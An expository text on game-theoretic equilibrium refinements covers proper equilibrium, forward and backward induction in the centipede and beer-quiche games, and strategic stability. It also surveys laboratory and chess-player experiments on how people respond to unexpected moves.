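In the two-route entry game, if the incumbent fights with probability f, the entrant expects 6 − 7f from Route 2 and 4 − 6f from Route 1. The difference is 2 − f, which is always positive. If r₁ and r₂ are the probabilities that the entrant takes Routes 1 and 2, every ε-proper combination therefore has

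r₁ ≤ ε r₂.

Fighting is a best response only if r₁ ≥ 2r₂, so the incumbent accommodates with probability nearly 1. Route 2 then gives the entrant nearly 6, so the entrant takes it. The only proper equilibrium is (Route 2, Accommodate).

### One table and many trees

Properness gives this result from the payoff table alone, although the table omits the order of moves. Backward reasoning gives the same result in the tree where the entrant first decides whether to come in and then picks a route. This agreement is an instance of a general theorem. Van Damme's *A relation between perfect equilibria in extensive form games and proper equilibria* (1984) proves that a proper equilibrium of a payoff table yields a quasi-perfect equilibrium in every game tree with that table. Quasi-perfect equilibria are also sequential. Kohlberg and Mertens proved a version of the theorem for sequential equilibrium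 in 1986.

The argument starts from an ε-proper combination close to the equilibrium. Every plan has positive probability, so play can reach every information set. If a plan leads to an information set and picks a poor action there, the player has another plan that is the same elsewhere but makes the best choices from that point on. This second plan has a higher expected payoff at the start of the game, because the other players' mistakes give play some chance of reaching that point. The player therefore uses the first plan at most ε times as often as the second. As ε goes to zero, the probability that a player who reaches the information set picks the poor action also goes to zero.

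*Proper rationalizability and backward induction* (1999) combines Myerson's ordering of mistakes with rationalizability, which does not assume that players predict one another correctly. In almost all finite games where everyone sees every earlier move, the only result is still the one that backward induction gives.

The theorem's converse does not hold for a single tree. Hillas and Kohlberg discuss an example of van Damme's, shown here with the strategies renamed.

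| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Low** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Safe** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

(Safe, R) is a Nash equilibrium, and R makes sense if player 1 is more likely to slip to Low than to High. But against R, High gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and Low gives 0, so properness requires slips to High to be far more likely than slips to Low. Player 2 would then choose L, and player 1 would switch to High for a payoff of 4.

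Whether this problem shows up in a game tree depends on the order of player 1's decisions. If player 1 first chooses whether to play High and then picks between Low and Safe, slips at the second decision can be more common than slips at the first, so (Safe, R) is quasi-perfect. If player 1 first chooses whether to play Safe and then picks between High and Low, High is the better choice at the second decision, so (Safe, R) is not quasi-perfect.

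An equilibrium that is quasi-perfect in every possible tree need not be proper. *On the Relation Between Perfect Equilibria in Extensive Form Games and Proper Equilibria* (Hillas 1996) gives a counterexample to an earlier conjecture by Hillas and Kohlberg that it must be. Player 2 has a bad option Y and two better ones, W and X. Properness requires Y to be much rarer than both, but no tree can guarantee this. If player 2 first decides whether to play W, and then chooses between X and Y, the tree makes Y rarer than X, but W can still be rarer than Y if player 2 likes W less than X. The equilibrium must be proper if the same sequence of slips supports it in every tree.

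### Beliefs in order of priority

*Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) replaces slips with lexicographic beliefs, so unexpected moves do not have to represent clumsiness. These beliefs work like alphabetical order. A player has a main theory of what the others will do, a second theory and perhaps more, each a probability distribution. The player compares strategies by the main theory and uses the second only to break a tie, then the third if a tie remains. One move is infinitely more likely than another if it first appears in an earlier theory.

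In a two-player game, a Nash equilibrium requires each player's strategy to be optimal under some such list whose main theory is correct. A perfect equilibrium also requires every strategy of the opponent to appear somewhere in the list. A proper equilibrium further requires that if the opponent, given their own payoffs and beliefs, prefers strategy b to strategy a, the player considers b infinitely more likely than a.

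In (Out, Fight), the incumbent's main theory is that the entrant stays out, in which case fighting and accommodating both yield 2. The incumbent could justify fighting with Route 1 as its second theory and Route 2 as its third. But an entrant who expects a fight gets −1 from Route 2 and −2 from Route 1, so a list of theories that respects the entrant's preferences puts Route 2 ahead of Route 1. Route 2 then breaks the tie in favor of accommodating, which yields 1 against it, while fighting yields −1.

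In a sequential equilibrium, players turn to a second theory only after an unexpected move has contradicted the first. Under lexicographic beliefs, they use the second theory from the start to choose between strategies that do equally well under the first, so they never choose a weakly dominated strategy. Blume and colleagues show how to convert a list of theories into small probabilities of mistakes by giving a little weight to the second theory, much less to the third, and so on.

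With three or more players, the list must come from a common prior and satisfy a strong form of independence between players, which applies to the unlikely theories as well as the main one. Blume and colleagues themselves call this independence "perhaps not totally compelling".

### Why would mistakes follow their cost?

Kleppe, Borm and Hendrickx (2012), in *A strategic foundation for proper equilibrium*, object that Myerson's story does not justify its central idea, that severe mistakes are much rarer than harmless ones. *Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) makes the same objection and gives players a more active role. For instance, suppose that each strategy has a small probability ε of being unavailable and players choose back-ups in advance. A player would use the second-best strategy with probability of about ε, and the third-best only if both better ones were unavailable, with probability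 of about ε². This produces Myerson's order through deliberate choices rather than accidents.

In *Evolution and Refinement with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, Weibull and van Damme (1999) let players control, with some effort, how likely they are to carry out the strategy they intend. All mistakes can then have probabilities of a similar size, and an equilibrium may pass either their test or Myerson's and fail the other. So observing that people take more care when more is at stake is not enough to support properness.

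In the two-route game, a much weaker assumption is enough: the threat fails as long as the worse mistake is not the more common one. Myerson's condition is more extreme because it considers only the order of the payoffs. If Route 1 always gave the entrant just a thousandth less than Route 2, slips onto Route 1 would still have to be negligibly rare compared with slips onto Route 2. Experiments can measure how closely the frequency of people's errors depends on the payoff lost, but it is hard to believe that so small a difference in payoff could have so large an effect.

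The definition also measures how much a player loses by a mistake on the assumption that everyone else follows the equilibrium being tested. This can bring the empty threat back. Suppose the entrant's list of strategies also includes a lottery that keeps it out with probability 3/4 and sends it in by Route 1 with probability 1/4. The entrant could already randomise this way, so the lottery adds no real opportunity. It is also strictly dominated, because the entrant would do better to replace Route 1 with Route 2.

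Against an incumbent who fights, the lottery lowers the entrant's payoff by 0.5 on average, while Route 2 lowers it by 1. Properness therefore requires slips to the lottery to be far more likely than slips onto Route 2. An incumbent who sees entry concludes that the entrant probably took Route 1, and fights. (Out, Fight) is now a proper equilibrium, so Myerson's complaint about dominated strategies also applies to his own concept.

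The incumbent's conclusion depends on the entrant believing the threat. An entrant who expected accommodation would get 1 on average from the lottery and 6 from Route 2, so the lottery would be the worse mistake. The conclusion also depends on how extreme Myerson's condition is. If slips directly onto Route 1 are negligible, fighting is optimal only when slips to the lottery are at least eight times as likely as slips onto Route 2, although a slip to the lottery loses the entrant half as much.

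*Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria* (2006) points out that the theorem about trees covers only trees with the same full table. A stronger requirement would also cover trees whose tables become the same after one deletes redundant strategies, such as the lottery. Proper equilibrium does not meet this requirement, because (Out, Fight) is proper in the table with the lottery but not sequential in the tree that omits the lottery and has the entrant first decide whether to come in and then pick a route.

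## Is an unexpected move a mistake or part of a plan?

Proper equilibrium treats every unexpected move as a mistake. But an entrant nobody expected may have come in on purpose. Players who reason by backward induction take an unexpected move as a slip and still expect rational play afterward. Players who reason by forward induction interpret past actions, whenever possible, as part of what van Damme calls "a grand plan that is globally optimal", and use that plan to predict what comes next.

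### The centipede game

The centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981, shows what is troubling about backward induction. Ann and Bob take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. The game ends when one of them stops, or after a fixed number of moves. *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann 1998) uses these payoffs, shown here for four moves.

| How the game ends | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
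| **Ann stops at move 1** | 2 | 1 |
| **Bob stops at move 2** | 1 | 4 |
| **Ann stops at move 3** | 4 | 3 |
| **Bob stops at move 4** | 3 | 6 |
| **Nobody stops** | 6 | 5 |

At move 4, Bob gets 6 by stopping and 5 by continuing, so he stops. Ann expects this and stops at move 3, for 4 rather than 3. Bob therefore stops at move 2 for 4 rather than 3, and Ann stops at move 1 for 2 rather than 1. Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 1, although they would have got 6 and 5 if both had continued at every move.

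Suppose Ann continues at move 1 anyway. By backward induction, Bob should now stop, because a rational Ann would stop at move 3. But by the same argument, a rational Ann would never have continued at move 1. If Bob thinks she will continue again with probability q, continuing gives him 3(1 − q) + 6q = 3 + 3q, since he can stop at move 4. That is more than the 4 he gets by stopping now if q is above 1/3.

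Bob's doubt about Ann's rationality can change her best move. If she thinks he will continue at move 2 with probability p, then continuing once and stopping at move 3 gives her an expected payoff of (1 − p) + 4p = 1 + 3p, which is more than 2 if p is above 1/3. A rational Ann might therefore continue to make Bob doubt her rationality. But if continuing can be rational, it is no longer evidence that she is irrational.

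### Aumann's theorem and its critics

Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction outcome in games where everyone sees every earlier move. He assumed payoffs for which backward induction has a single solution. According to *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022), it is enough to have no relevant ties, meaning that no player is indifferent between two endings that follow from different choices at one of that player's turns.

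The theorem uses a demanding condition that Aumann calls substantive rationality. At every position where players might move, including those they know will never arise, they must not know of a strategy that would do better from there on than their own. In the centipede, Bob is rational at move 4, so he plans to stop there. Ann knows this and is rational at move 3, so she plans to stop too. Bob knows all of this at move 2, so he also plans to stop, and the same reasoning continues back to the start.

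Samet (2005), in *Counterfactuals in wonderland*, explains that players in this model stay on the path because they know that everyone would return to backward induction after a deviation. The players would have to regain common knowledge of rationality after a move that contradicts it. Samet compares this to Humpty Dumpty, who is sure he will not fall and equally sure that the king's men would pick him up if he did.

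Binmore (1997), in *Rationality and backward induction*, doubts that formal models of this kind capture what matters. A player decides not to deviate by considering what would happen afterwards. If deviating is irrational, the others would be foolish to ignore this evidence of irrationality when they respond. Aumann had insisted that his theorem implies nothing about what players would do off the path. Binmore answers that nobody can judge whether staying on the path is rational without knowing what players would do off it.

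Binmore also defends a Nash equilibrium of the three-move centipede in which the first player stops at once and the second would continue with probability 1/3. The four-move game has a similar equilibrium. If Bob would continue with probability 1/3 at move 2, Ann's expected payoff is 2 whether she stops or continues, so continuing would not be irrational. But Bob is willing to randomise only if he thinks there is a 1/3 chance that Ann will continue at move 3, which makes sense for her only if she expects him to continue at move 4. The equilibrium therefore still depends on Bob having some doubt that Ann is rational or that she thinks he is.

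Aumann (1998) replies without using plans for positions that play never reaches. He assumes only common knowledge that players will choose rationally when they actually move. This weaker condition guarantees backward induction in the centipede, though not in every game. Suppose move 3 were the last move that play could reach. Bob would know at move 2 that Ann would stop at move 3 and leave him with a payoff of 3, so he would stop and take 4, and play would not reach move 3. The same reasoning applies to every move after the first.

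The proof is valid, but it relies on a strong notion of knowledge. Aumann points out that the players must be absolutely certain, and that belief with probability one is not enough. Since nobody can know something false, no player in his model ever sees a move that contradicts what they knew. *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games* (Reny, 1995) uses common belief instead, which an unexpected move can destroy. Players may then rationally depart from backward induction even if they all begin by believing in one another's rationality. For example, Ann may be sure that Bob is rational and that, if she continues once, he will expect her to continue again. She continues, he continues, and she stops at move 3 with a payoff of 4. In the game Reny studies, rationality cannot remain common belief in every possible play.

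The dispute is largely about how players would revise their beliefs. In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Halpern examines a related disagreement between Aumann and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality need not lead to backward induction. Halpern shows that both men's results hold, because they interpret "if the player were to reach this position" differently. In *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction*, Balkenborg and Winter (1994) find that backward induction only requires each player to know that players will be rational at later positions, not that they were rational at earlier ones, which is what it means to treat a deviation as a slip. Binmore himself later argued, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011), that a suitable reinterpretation of knowledge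 can justify Aumann's claim.

Hillas and Kohlberg defend backward induction as a test of whether a rational player would avoid a move. We suppose that the player makes the move and work out what could follow. If rational play from there could leave the player no better off, we conclude that the player would avoid the move, and what anyone would do after it hardly matters. This supports the prediction that Ann stops at once much more strongly than the prediction that Bob would stop at move 2.

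### Giving up a sure payoff

Hillas and Kohlberg illustrate forward induction with a game that Kohlberg and Mertens devised. Rowena can stay out, or come in and play a battle of the sexes, a coordination game in which each player prefers a different way of coordinating. Colin sees whether she comes in, but not whether she picks A or B.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| **In, A** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
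| **In, B** | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

If Rowena expects Colin to pick b, she stays out, since coming in would give her at most 1. This equilibrium is subgame perfect, because B and b are best responses to each other once she is in. But if she does come in, she has given up a sure 2. B could never give her more than 1, so if she is rational she must be planning A, and Colin should pick a. Rowena can work this out in advance, so she comes in and gets 4.

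The equilibrium in which Rowena stays out is proper as well as subgame perfect. If Colin would pick b, coming in and picking B lowers her payoff by 1, while picking A lowers it by 2. Under properness, B is therefore a far more likely mistake than A, and b is the best response to B. Colin would expect A instead if he took her coming in as part of a sensible plan rather than as the mistake that lowers her payoff least.

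Yet redrawing the tree lets Hillas and Kohlberg reach the forward induction result by backward induction alone. Suppose Rowena first decides whether to take the sure 2. If she declines it, she can pick A, B or a lottery that gives the same result as staying out with probability 3/4 and otherwise brings her in to play A. The lottery is redundant, like the entrant's in the two-route game. It gives her 2.5 if Colin would pick a and 1.5 if he would pick b, so it is always better than B. Once B is ruled out, Colin's best response is a, and the only subgame perfect equilibrium has Rowena coming in and picking A. Hillas and Kohlberg report the same pattern in every example they examined. If a solution must not depend on how the tree is drawn, it can hardly treat a hidden choice already made differently from one still to come.

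### Beer and quiche

Economists often apply forward induction to signalling games, in which one player has private information that their actions may reveal. In a well-known 1987 example by In-Koo Cho and David Kreps, a stranger is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only he knows which. A bully watches him have beer or quiche for breakfast and then decides whether to fight him. The stranger gets 1 for having his preferred breakfast, which is beer if he is strong and quiche if he is weak, and another 2 for avoiding a fight. The bully gets 1 for fighting a weak stranger or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise.

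In one sequential equilibrium, both kinds of stranger have beer, and the bully would fight anyone who had quiche. In another, both have quiche, and the bully would fight anyone who had beer. In both, the bully leaves the stranger alone after the usual breakfast, because the stranger is probably strong. The quiche equilibrium requires the bully to believe that a stranger who has beer is at least as likely to be weak as strong. This belief can arise if weak strangers choose beer by mistake much more often than strong ones.

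Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion rules out such a belief. A weak stranger gets 3 in the quiche equilibrium and could get at most 2 from beer, so he has no reason to try it. A strong stranger gets 2 and could get 3 from beer if the bully left him alone. The bully should therefore conclude that anyone who has beer is strong, and leave him alone. Strong strangers would then switch to beer, so the quiche equilibrium fails the criterion. The beer equilibrium satisfies it, because only a weak stranger could gain from quiche, and the bully would want to fight him.

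To state the criterion in general, write u\*(t) for what type t of the informed player gets in equilibrium. After an action m that no type was supposed to take, the other player rules out every type for which

u\*(t) > max over r of u(t, m, r),

where r covers all responses that would be optimal under some belief. The equilibrium fails if, for some remaining type t′,

u\*(t′) < min over r of u(t′, m, r),

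where r now covers only responses that are optimal under beliefs that exclude the types already ruled out.

Cho and Kreps discuss an objection that they credit to the economist Joseph Stiglitz. If the bully infers from beer that a stranger is strong, he should infer from quiche that the stranger is weak. The weak stranger would then get 1 from quiche and a fight, instead of the 3 that made beer look pointless, so he would have beer too and get 2. The quiche equilibrium still fails in this game, because both types end up having beer and the bully still leaves them alone. But the objection exposes a weakness in the criterion, which compares each deviation with payoffs that the stranger would no longer receive if everyone followed the argument.

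### The most rational explanation

Extensive-form rationalizability, which Pearce introduced in 1984, extends forward induction to players who may predict one another wrongly. Each player explains an observed move by assuming that whoever made it is as rational as the move allows.

The solution is found by eliminating strategies in rounds. Players have beliefs about one another's strategies at every information set and revise them by Bayes' rule where they can. The first round keeps every strategy that is optimal under some such beliefs at each information set it allows play to reach. In later rounds, a player who reaches an information set must be certain that the others are using surviving strategies if those strategies could have led there. If they could not, the player assumes that the others are using strategies that survived the most recent round that can explain what happened. *On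 Rationalizability in Extensive Games* (Battigalli, 1997) describes this as a hierarchy of nested hypotheses that all players share. A player keeps the most demanding hypothesis until a move contradicts it, and then adopts the next.

Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi showed in 2002 what players must believe for this procedure to work. A player strongly believes something if they are certain of it at the start and at every information set that does not contradict it. The procedure finds the strategies consistent with rationality and common strong belief in rationality. That is, players are rational, strongly believe that the others are rational, strongly believe that the others are both rational and hold that same strong belief, and so on. The model must also include every possible belief. Otherwise a player might find a move inexplicable only because the model lacks the belief that would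 justify it.

In the two-route entry game, the first round again eliminates Route 1. A rational entrant could still have entered, but only by Route 2, so an incumbent who sees entry must be certain of Route 2 and accommodate. The second round therefore eliminates Fight. The entrant expects this and takes Route 2 for a payoff of 6. Unlike Myerson's test, the procedure gives the same answer if the entrant's list includes the lottery between staying out and Route 1, because a rational entrant would never choose that lottery either.

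The procedure may also resolve the centipede paradox. The first round eliminates Bob's plan to continue at move 4, and the second eliminates Ann's plan to continue at move 3. If Ann unexpectedly continues at move 1, Bob still sees her as rational and concludes that she wrongly expected him to continue at move 2. He expects her to stop at move 3, so he stops at move 2. Ann foresees this and stops at move 1. Battigalli proved that in any game where players see all earlier moves and there are no relevant ties, this procedure leads to the same path as backward induction.

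### Strategic stability

Kohlberg and Mertens wanted a solution that would respect both backward and forward induction. According to Hillas and Kohlberg, such a solution should also exist for every game, avoid weakly dominated strategies, survive the deletion of dominated strategies, and stay the same when a theorist redraws the game tree or adds a redundant strategy.

No single equilibrium can always meet these demands, as an example that Hillas and Kohlberg take from Kohlberg and Mertens shows.

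| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Safe strictly dominates both Up and Down. If we delete Down, Left weakly dominates Right, so the solution should be (Safe, Left). If we delete Up instead, Right weakly dominates Left, so the solution should be (Safe, Right).

Backward induction also conflicts with the requirement to ignore redundant strategies. Suppose player 1 can take 1 or play matching pennies, where the winner gets 2 from the loser and player 1 wins if the coins match. Player 1 takes the 1, but if player 1 refuses it, player 2 should show heads with probability 1/2 in the subgame that follows. Now suppose the subgame also offers player 1 a lottery with an even chance of taking the 1 after all or showing heads. This lottery is redundant too, but sequential equilibrium now requires player 2 to show heads with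 probability 5/12.

This is why Kohlberg and Mertens's solution is a set of equilibria. Every version of the game with small enough slips must have an equilibrium close to the set. They call a set strategically stable if it is closed, meets this condition, and contains no smaller closed set that also meets it. In the two-route game, the equilibria in which the entrant stays out do not contain a stable set, because there is no equilibrium close to them when slips onto Route 1 are less than twice as common as slips onto Route 2. In Rowena and Colin's game, staying out fails the same test when slips to A are more than four times as common as slips to B.

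The 1986 definition of stable sets did not always meet its own requirements, and Faruk Gul found a game with a stable set that gives a different outcome from the only subgame perfect equilibrium. Mertens later produced definitions that satisfy all the requirements, but they rely on algebraic topology and are hard to translate into anything a player might think. Stable sets can also leave open what players would do off the equilibrium path. Suppose player 1 can take 3 or make a move after which nobody can get more than 2. Backward induction may select one response to that move, while the stable set allows any. Hillas and Kohlberg find this reasonable, since a rational player 1 will take the 3, but they call their own understanding of solutions that are sets "very incomplete and sketchy".

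Some game theorists think that forward induction should rule out more than stability does. Van Damme proposed in 1989 that if exactly one equilibrium of the inner game gives a player more than the outside option, the player should come in and both should play that equilibrium. He gave an example in which staying out is stable. Hillas and Kohlberg defend the stable outcome, arguing that the second player may reasonably be unsure which action the first player came in to take. Van Damme's proposal requires a surprised player to infer which equilibrium the other expects, not just that the other has some rational plan.

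### When the readings conflict

Reny (1992), in *Rationality in Extensive-Form Games*, imagines a book called "Theory of Games" that anyone can consult for a rational decision, and asks whether it could ever recommend anything other than backward induction. The following game, constructed for this text, shows how it might. Ann and Bob move in the same order as in the centipede game, but with different payoffs.

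| How the game ends | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann stops at move 1** | 3 | 3 |
| **Bob stops at move 2** | 2 | 1 |
| **Ann stops at move 3** | 1 | 0 |
| **Bob stops at move 4** | 0 | 2 |
| **Nobody stops** | 5 | 0 |

By backward induction, Bob would stop at move 4, Ann would stop at move 3 to avoid getting 0, Bob would stop at move 2 because 1 is better than 0, and so Ann would stop at move 1. If she continues instead, she gives up a payoff of 3, which she can beat only if nobody stops. Her move is rational only if she plans to continue again and hopes that Bob will too. By forward induction, Bob should therefore continue at move 2, let Ann continue at move 3, and then stop at move 4 for a payoff of 2.

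Ann should stop at once under both kinds of induction, but they differ on what Bob should do if she does not. If Bob gives probability p to a plan and 1 − p to a slip, his expected payoff is 2p from continuing and 1 from stopping, so he should continue if he thinks a plan is more likely than a slip. He cannot work out which is more likely from the payoffs. A slip requires Ann to have acted against her own intentions, while a plan requires her to believe that Bob would give up 2 for nothing at the last move. That belief is foolish, but acting on it is rational in the game theorist's sense.

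Neither reading is therefore the only rational one. Each adds an assumption about how people revise their beliefs after a surprise, and the better assumption depends on the situation. A slip is more plausible when it is easy to press the wrong button, and a plan is more plausible when someone has had time to think and has knowingly given up a good payoff. How often people reason in each way is a question for experiments. In the two-route entry game, the incumbent should accommodate under either reading, unless it thinks the worse slip is much more common than the other.

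## How do people respond to unexpected moves in experiments?

In laboratory centipede games, people often reach the later positions, even though backward induction predicts that the first player will stop at once. *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) reports the first such experiment. The table shows the payoffs in the four-move version.

| How the game ends | First player | Second player |
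|---|---|---|
| **First player takes at move 1** | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| **Second player takes at move 2** | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| **First player takes at move 3** | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| **Second player takes at move 4** | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| **Nobody takes** | $6.40 | $1.60 |

*Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, describes an experiment in which 138 students played for cash and met each opponent only once. Some sessions used six moves or higher stakes. Only one student took the money at every opportunity, and nine always passed. Most games ended after one or two passes, and they tended to end sooner as a session went on.

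Passing is less reckless than it looks. Before the last move, a player who passes gets half as much as by taking now if the opponent then takes. If the opponent passes too, the player can get four times as much. If the opponent passes with probability p, passing is better when

(1 − p)/2 + 4p > 1,

which means p > 1/7.

McKelvey and Palfrey suggested that players think a few of their opponents are altruists. A selfish player then has a reason to pass early and be mistaken for one. In a later experiment, they and Mark Fey tested this explanation by keeping the total amount of money fixed. The players started with equal pots, and each pass made the division more unequal. An altruist has no reason to pass in this game. All of the games ended early, but more than half continued beyond the first move.

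### Chess players

Perhaps most people cannot reason backwards. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field Centipedes*, tested highly ranked chess players, who do so for a living. In their six-move game, the first player could take $4 and leave $1 for the second, and the payoffs rose to $256 and $64 if nobody took. The first player stopped at once in 69% of pairs. *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020), which tabulates their data, counts 211 pairs. All 26 grandmasters who moved first stopped at once, as did 22 of the 29 International Masters, who hold the next-highest title. Among students, 7.5% of first players stopped at once.

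Palacios-Huerta and Volij also had people play the game ten times in a laboratory. Chess players facing one another soon settled on stopping immediately, while students facing one another did not. Immediate stopping was ten times as common when students faced chess players as when they faced other students. Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that players' rationality and their view of their opponents' rationality mattered more than altruism.

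Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, repeated the tournament experiment in the United States with the same payoffs and got almost the opposite result. Only 3.9% of 102 first movers stopped at once, compared with about 5% in McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment. None of the 16 grandmasters who moved first stopped at once.

The American players also played "race to 100", in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, 20, 30 and so on. Generosity and doubts about the opponent don't matter here, so the game tests backward reasoning more directly. In 57% of pairs, one player had found the solution by the time the total reached 10. When players could add numbers up to 10, the winning totals became 1, 12, 23 and so on, and only 13% of pairs solved the game on the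 first move. Of the fifteen people who played both versions perfectly, ten moved first in the centipede game, and none of them ended it on the first move.

First movers who passed earned $44.85 on average, compared with the $4 they could have taken. Levitt and colleagues suggest that tournament players are used to cooperating, since some agree on draws or share prizes. Their suggestion doesn't explain why the players in the earlier study behaved so differently.

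Even in that study, stopping may not have been the most profitable choice. Of the 11 International Masters and Federation Masters who passed at the first move, eight got $2 because their opponents stopped and three went on to take $16, for an average of about $5.80. Eleven games are too few to establish whether passing was more profitable, but they show why a high rate of stopping does not prove that stopping was the best response.

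Experience does not always bring people closer to backward induction. In *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*, Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a six-step centipede game. 164 participants played a version that paid them nothing if nobody stopped, and another 162 played one that would then split the money equally between them and their partners. Backward induction predicts an immediate stop in both versions. In the equal-split version, the share of games that ended at the first step fell from 30% to 15% when people played a second time. Participants who departed from backward induction tended to be more generous in a separate task, but scores on a test of careful reasoning did not predict how people played.

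### Mistakes with a measurable size

Quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, assumes that people choose better actions more often but not always. In its most common form, player i chooses action a with probability

pᵢ(a) = exp(λuᵢ(a)) / Σ_b exp(λuᵢ(b)).

Here uᵢ(a) is the expected payoff from a when everyone else makes mistakes in the same way, and the sum covers all of player i's actions. λ measures how strongly payoffs affect choices. If λ is zero, people choose at random, and as λ grows, they come closer to always choosing a best response. Experimenters estimate λ from the choices people make.

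If action a pays d less than action b, then

pᵢ(a) / pᵢ(b) = exp(−λd).

When λ is 1, an action whose expected payoff is 1 lower than another's is about 37% as common, and one whose expected payoff is 3 lower is about 5% as common. Mistakes therefore have a fixed, positive probability at a given λ, whereas in Selten's and Myerson's tests that probability shrinks to zero. Two mistakes with slightly different expected payoffs are also almost equally common, which Selten's test does not require and Myerson's does not allow.

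This model rules out the empty threat in the two-route entry game for any positive λ. Route 1 always gives the entrant a lower payoff than Route 2, so the entrant chooses it less often. An incumbent who sees entry therefore assigns Route 1 a probability m below 1/2. The incumbent's expected payoff from accommodating is 2 − 3m higher than from fighting, so the incumbent fights less than half the time. Route 2 then gives the entrant an expected payoff above 2.5, and the entrant chooses it most often.

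In the centipede game, a few mistakes near the end make it worthwhile to pass earlier. The model fitted both the growing and the fixed-sum versions without assuming altruism. But mistakes alone do not seem to explain how the American chess players behaved. Of those who reached the last move, 37% passed, although it cost them $64. A λ that produces this rate implies that only about 58% of first movers would pass, given the $44.85 they earned on average by doing so, but 96% did. This rough calculation assumes that errors depend on the number of dollars lost, but it suggests that many players who passed at the end were being generous on purpose.

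### Steps of reasoning

People may also expect others to reason less carefully than they do. In a guessing game that Rosemarie Nagel studied in 1995, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to the target, two thirds of the average, wins. The target cannot exceed 66⅔, since the average cannot exceed 100. If everyone works this out and guesses no higher than 66⅔, the target cannot exceed 44⁴⁄₉, and so on. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0.

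Nagel's subjects guessed about 36 on average in the first round. In a Danish newspaper contest with more than 19,000 entrants and a prize of 5,000 kroner, the average guess was about 33. Someone who picked 0 would have been far from the target of 22.

Level-k models explain such guesses by how many steps of reasoning people take. A level-0 player picks at random, so the average guess is 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks 33, a level-2 player expects 33 and picks 22, and so on. Most people seem to take no more than three steps. Their guesses fall with repetition because they see after each round how far the others reasoned.

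A related model, the dynamic cognitive hierarchy, applies the same idea to game trees. Players believe that everyone else reasons at a lower level than they do, and they revise their beliefs about those levels as the game goes on. A level-0 player might make any move, so every move has positive probability and players can always use Bayes' rule.

Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, used this model to predict the effect of changing how people submit their choices. Each of 192 participants played six centipede games in three ways. In one, they chose move by move. In another, each player picked one of four plans: take at the first, second or third turn, or never take. A level-0 player has a 1/2 chance of taking at the first turn when choosing move by move, but only a 1/4 chance when picking a plan. Higher-level players anticipate this, so the model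 predicts that games will end later when people pick plans.

The prediction was correct, although the difference was small. Games ended at an average position of 3.86 when people chose move by move and 4.00 when they picked one of the four plans. When people specified an action for every turn, including turns their own plan would not reach, the average was again 3.86. Redrawing the game therefore changed people's behaviour slightly, although Kohlberg and Mertens thought that redrawing a game should not affect its solution. A model that combined levels of reasoning with quantal response fitted the data best.

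These models have limits too. Wolff (2023), in *Heuristic Centered-Belief Players*, studied simple games in which players try not to match one another, and found that none of the popular behavioural models predicted the most common pattern of choices. About a quarter of the players believed their opponents were most likely to choose options near the middle of the list.

### Beliefs after an unexpected message

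Signalling games allow a more direct test of the refinements, because a receiver has to interpret a message that nobody would send in a given equilibrium. In *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games* (1990; journal version 1994), Banks, Camerer and Porter designed six games to separate each refinement from the next. Each game had two equilibria, and only one of them satisfied the stricter condition.

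In the game that tested the intuitive criterion, a sender was equally likely to be type 1 or type 2 and chose among three messages. In the less refined equilibrium, both types send message 2, which gives type 1 a payoff of 3 and type 2 a payoff of 2. Message 1 could give type 1 at most 2 but could give type 2 as much as 3. A receiver who sees message 1 should therefore conclude that it came from type 2. The receiver's best response would then give type 2 a payoff of 3, so type 2 would switch to message 1.

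Other games tested stricter conditions. Under divinity, if one type would gain from an unexpected message in more cases than another, the receiver should not lower the relative probability of that type after seeing the message. Universal divinity requires the receiver to consider only that type. A still stricter condition, never a weak best response, excludes a type if another type would strictly gain from sending the message whenever the first is indifferent about sending it. Strategic stability is even stricter.

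Banks and colleagues held 13 sessions with students at three universities and technical staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Each session had six participants, who played in new, anonymous pairs every period and earned about $20 on average. The table shows the results for periods 6 to 10 of each game.

| Condition tested | More refined equilibrium | Less refined equilibrium | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
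| **Sequential equilibrium** | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| **Intuitive criterion** | 68% | 3% | 29% |
| **Divinity** | 43% | 10% | 47% |
| **Universal divinity** | 37% | 32% | 31% |
| **Never a weak best response** | 20% | 43% | 37% |
| **Strategic stability** | 56% | 6% | 38% |

Sequential equilibrium and the intuitive criterion predicted play well after only five periods of practice. In some sessions, people played the same game for 20 periods. In the last ten periods, the intuitive equilibrium accounted for every outcome, but the universally divine equilibrium accounted for only 23%.

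The results do not show that people obey every condition up to a certain level of strictness. Both equilibria in the divinity game satisfy the intuitive criterion, yet together they accounted for only 53% of outcomes. The more refined equilibrium is strategically stable in every game, but people played it much more often in some games than in others.

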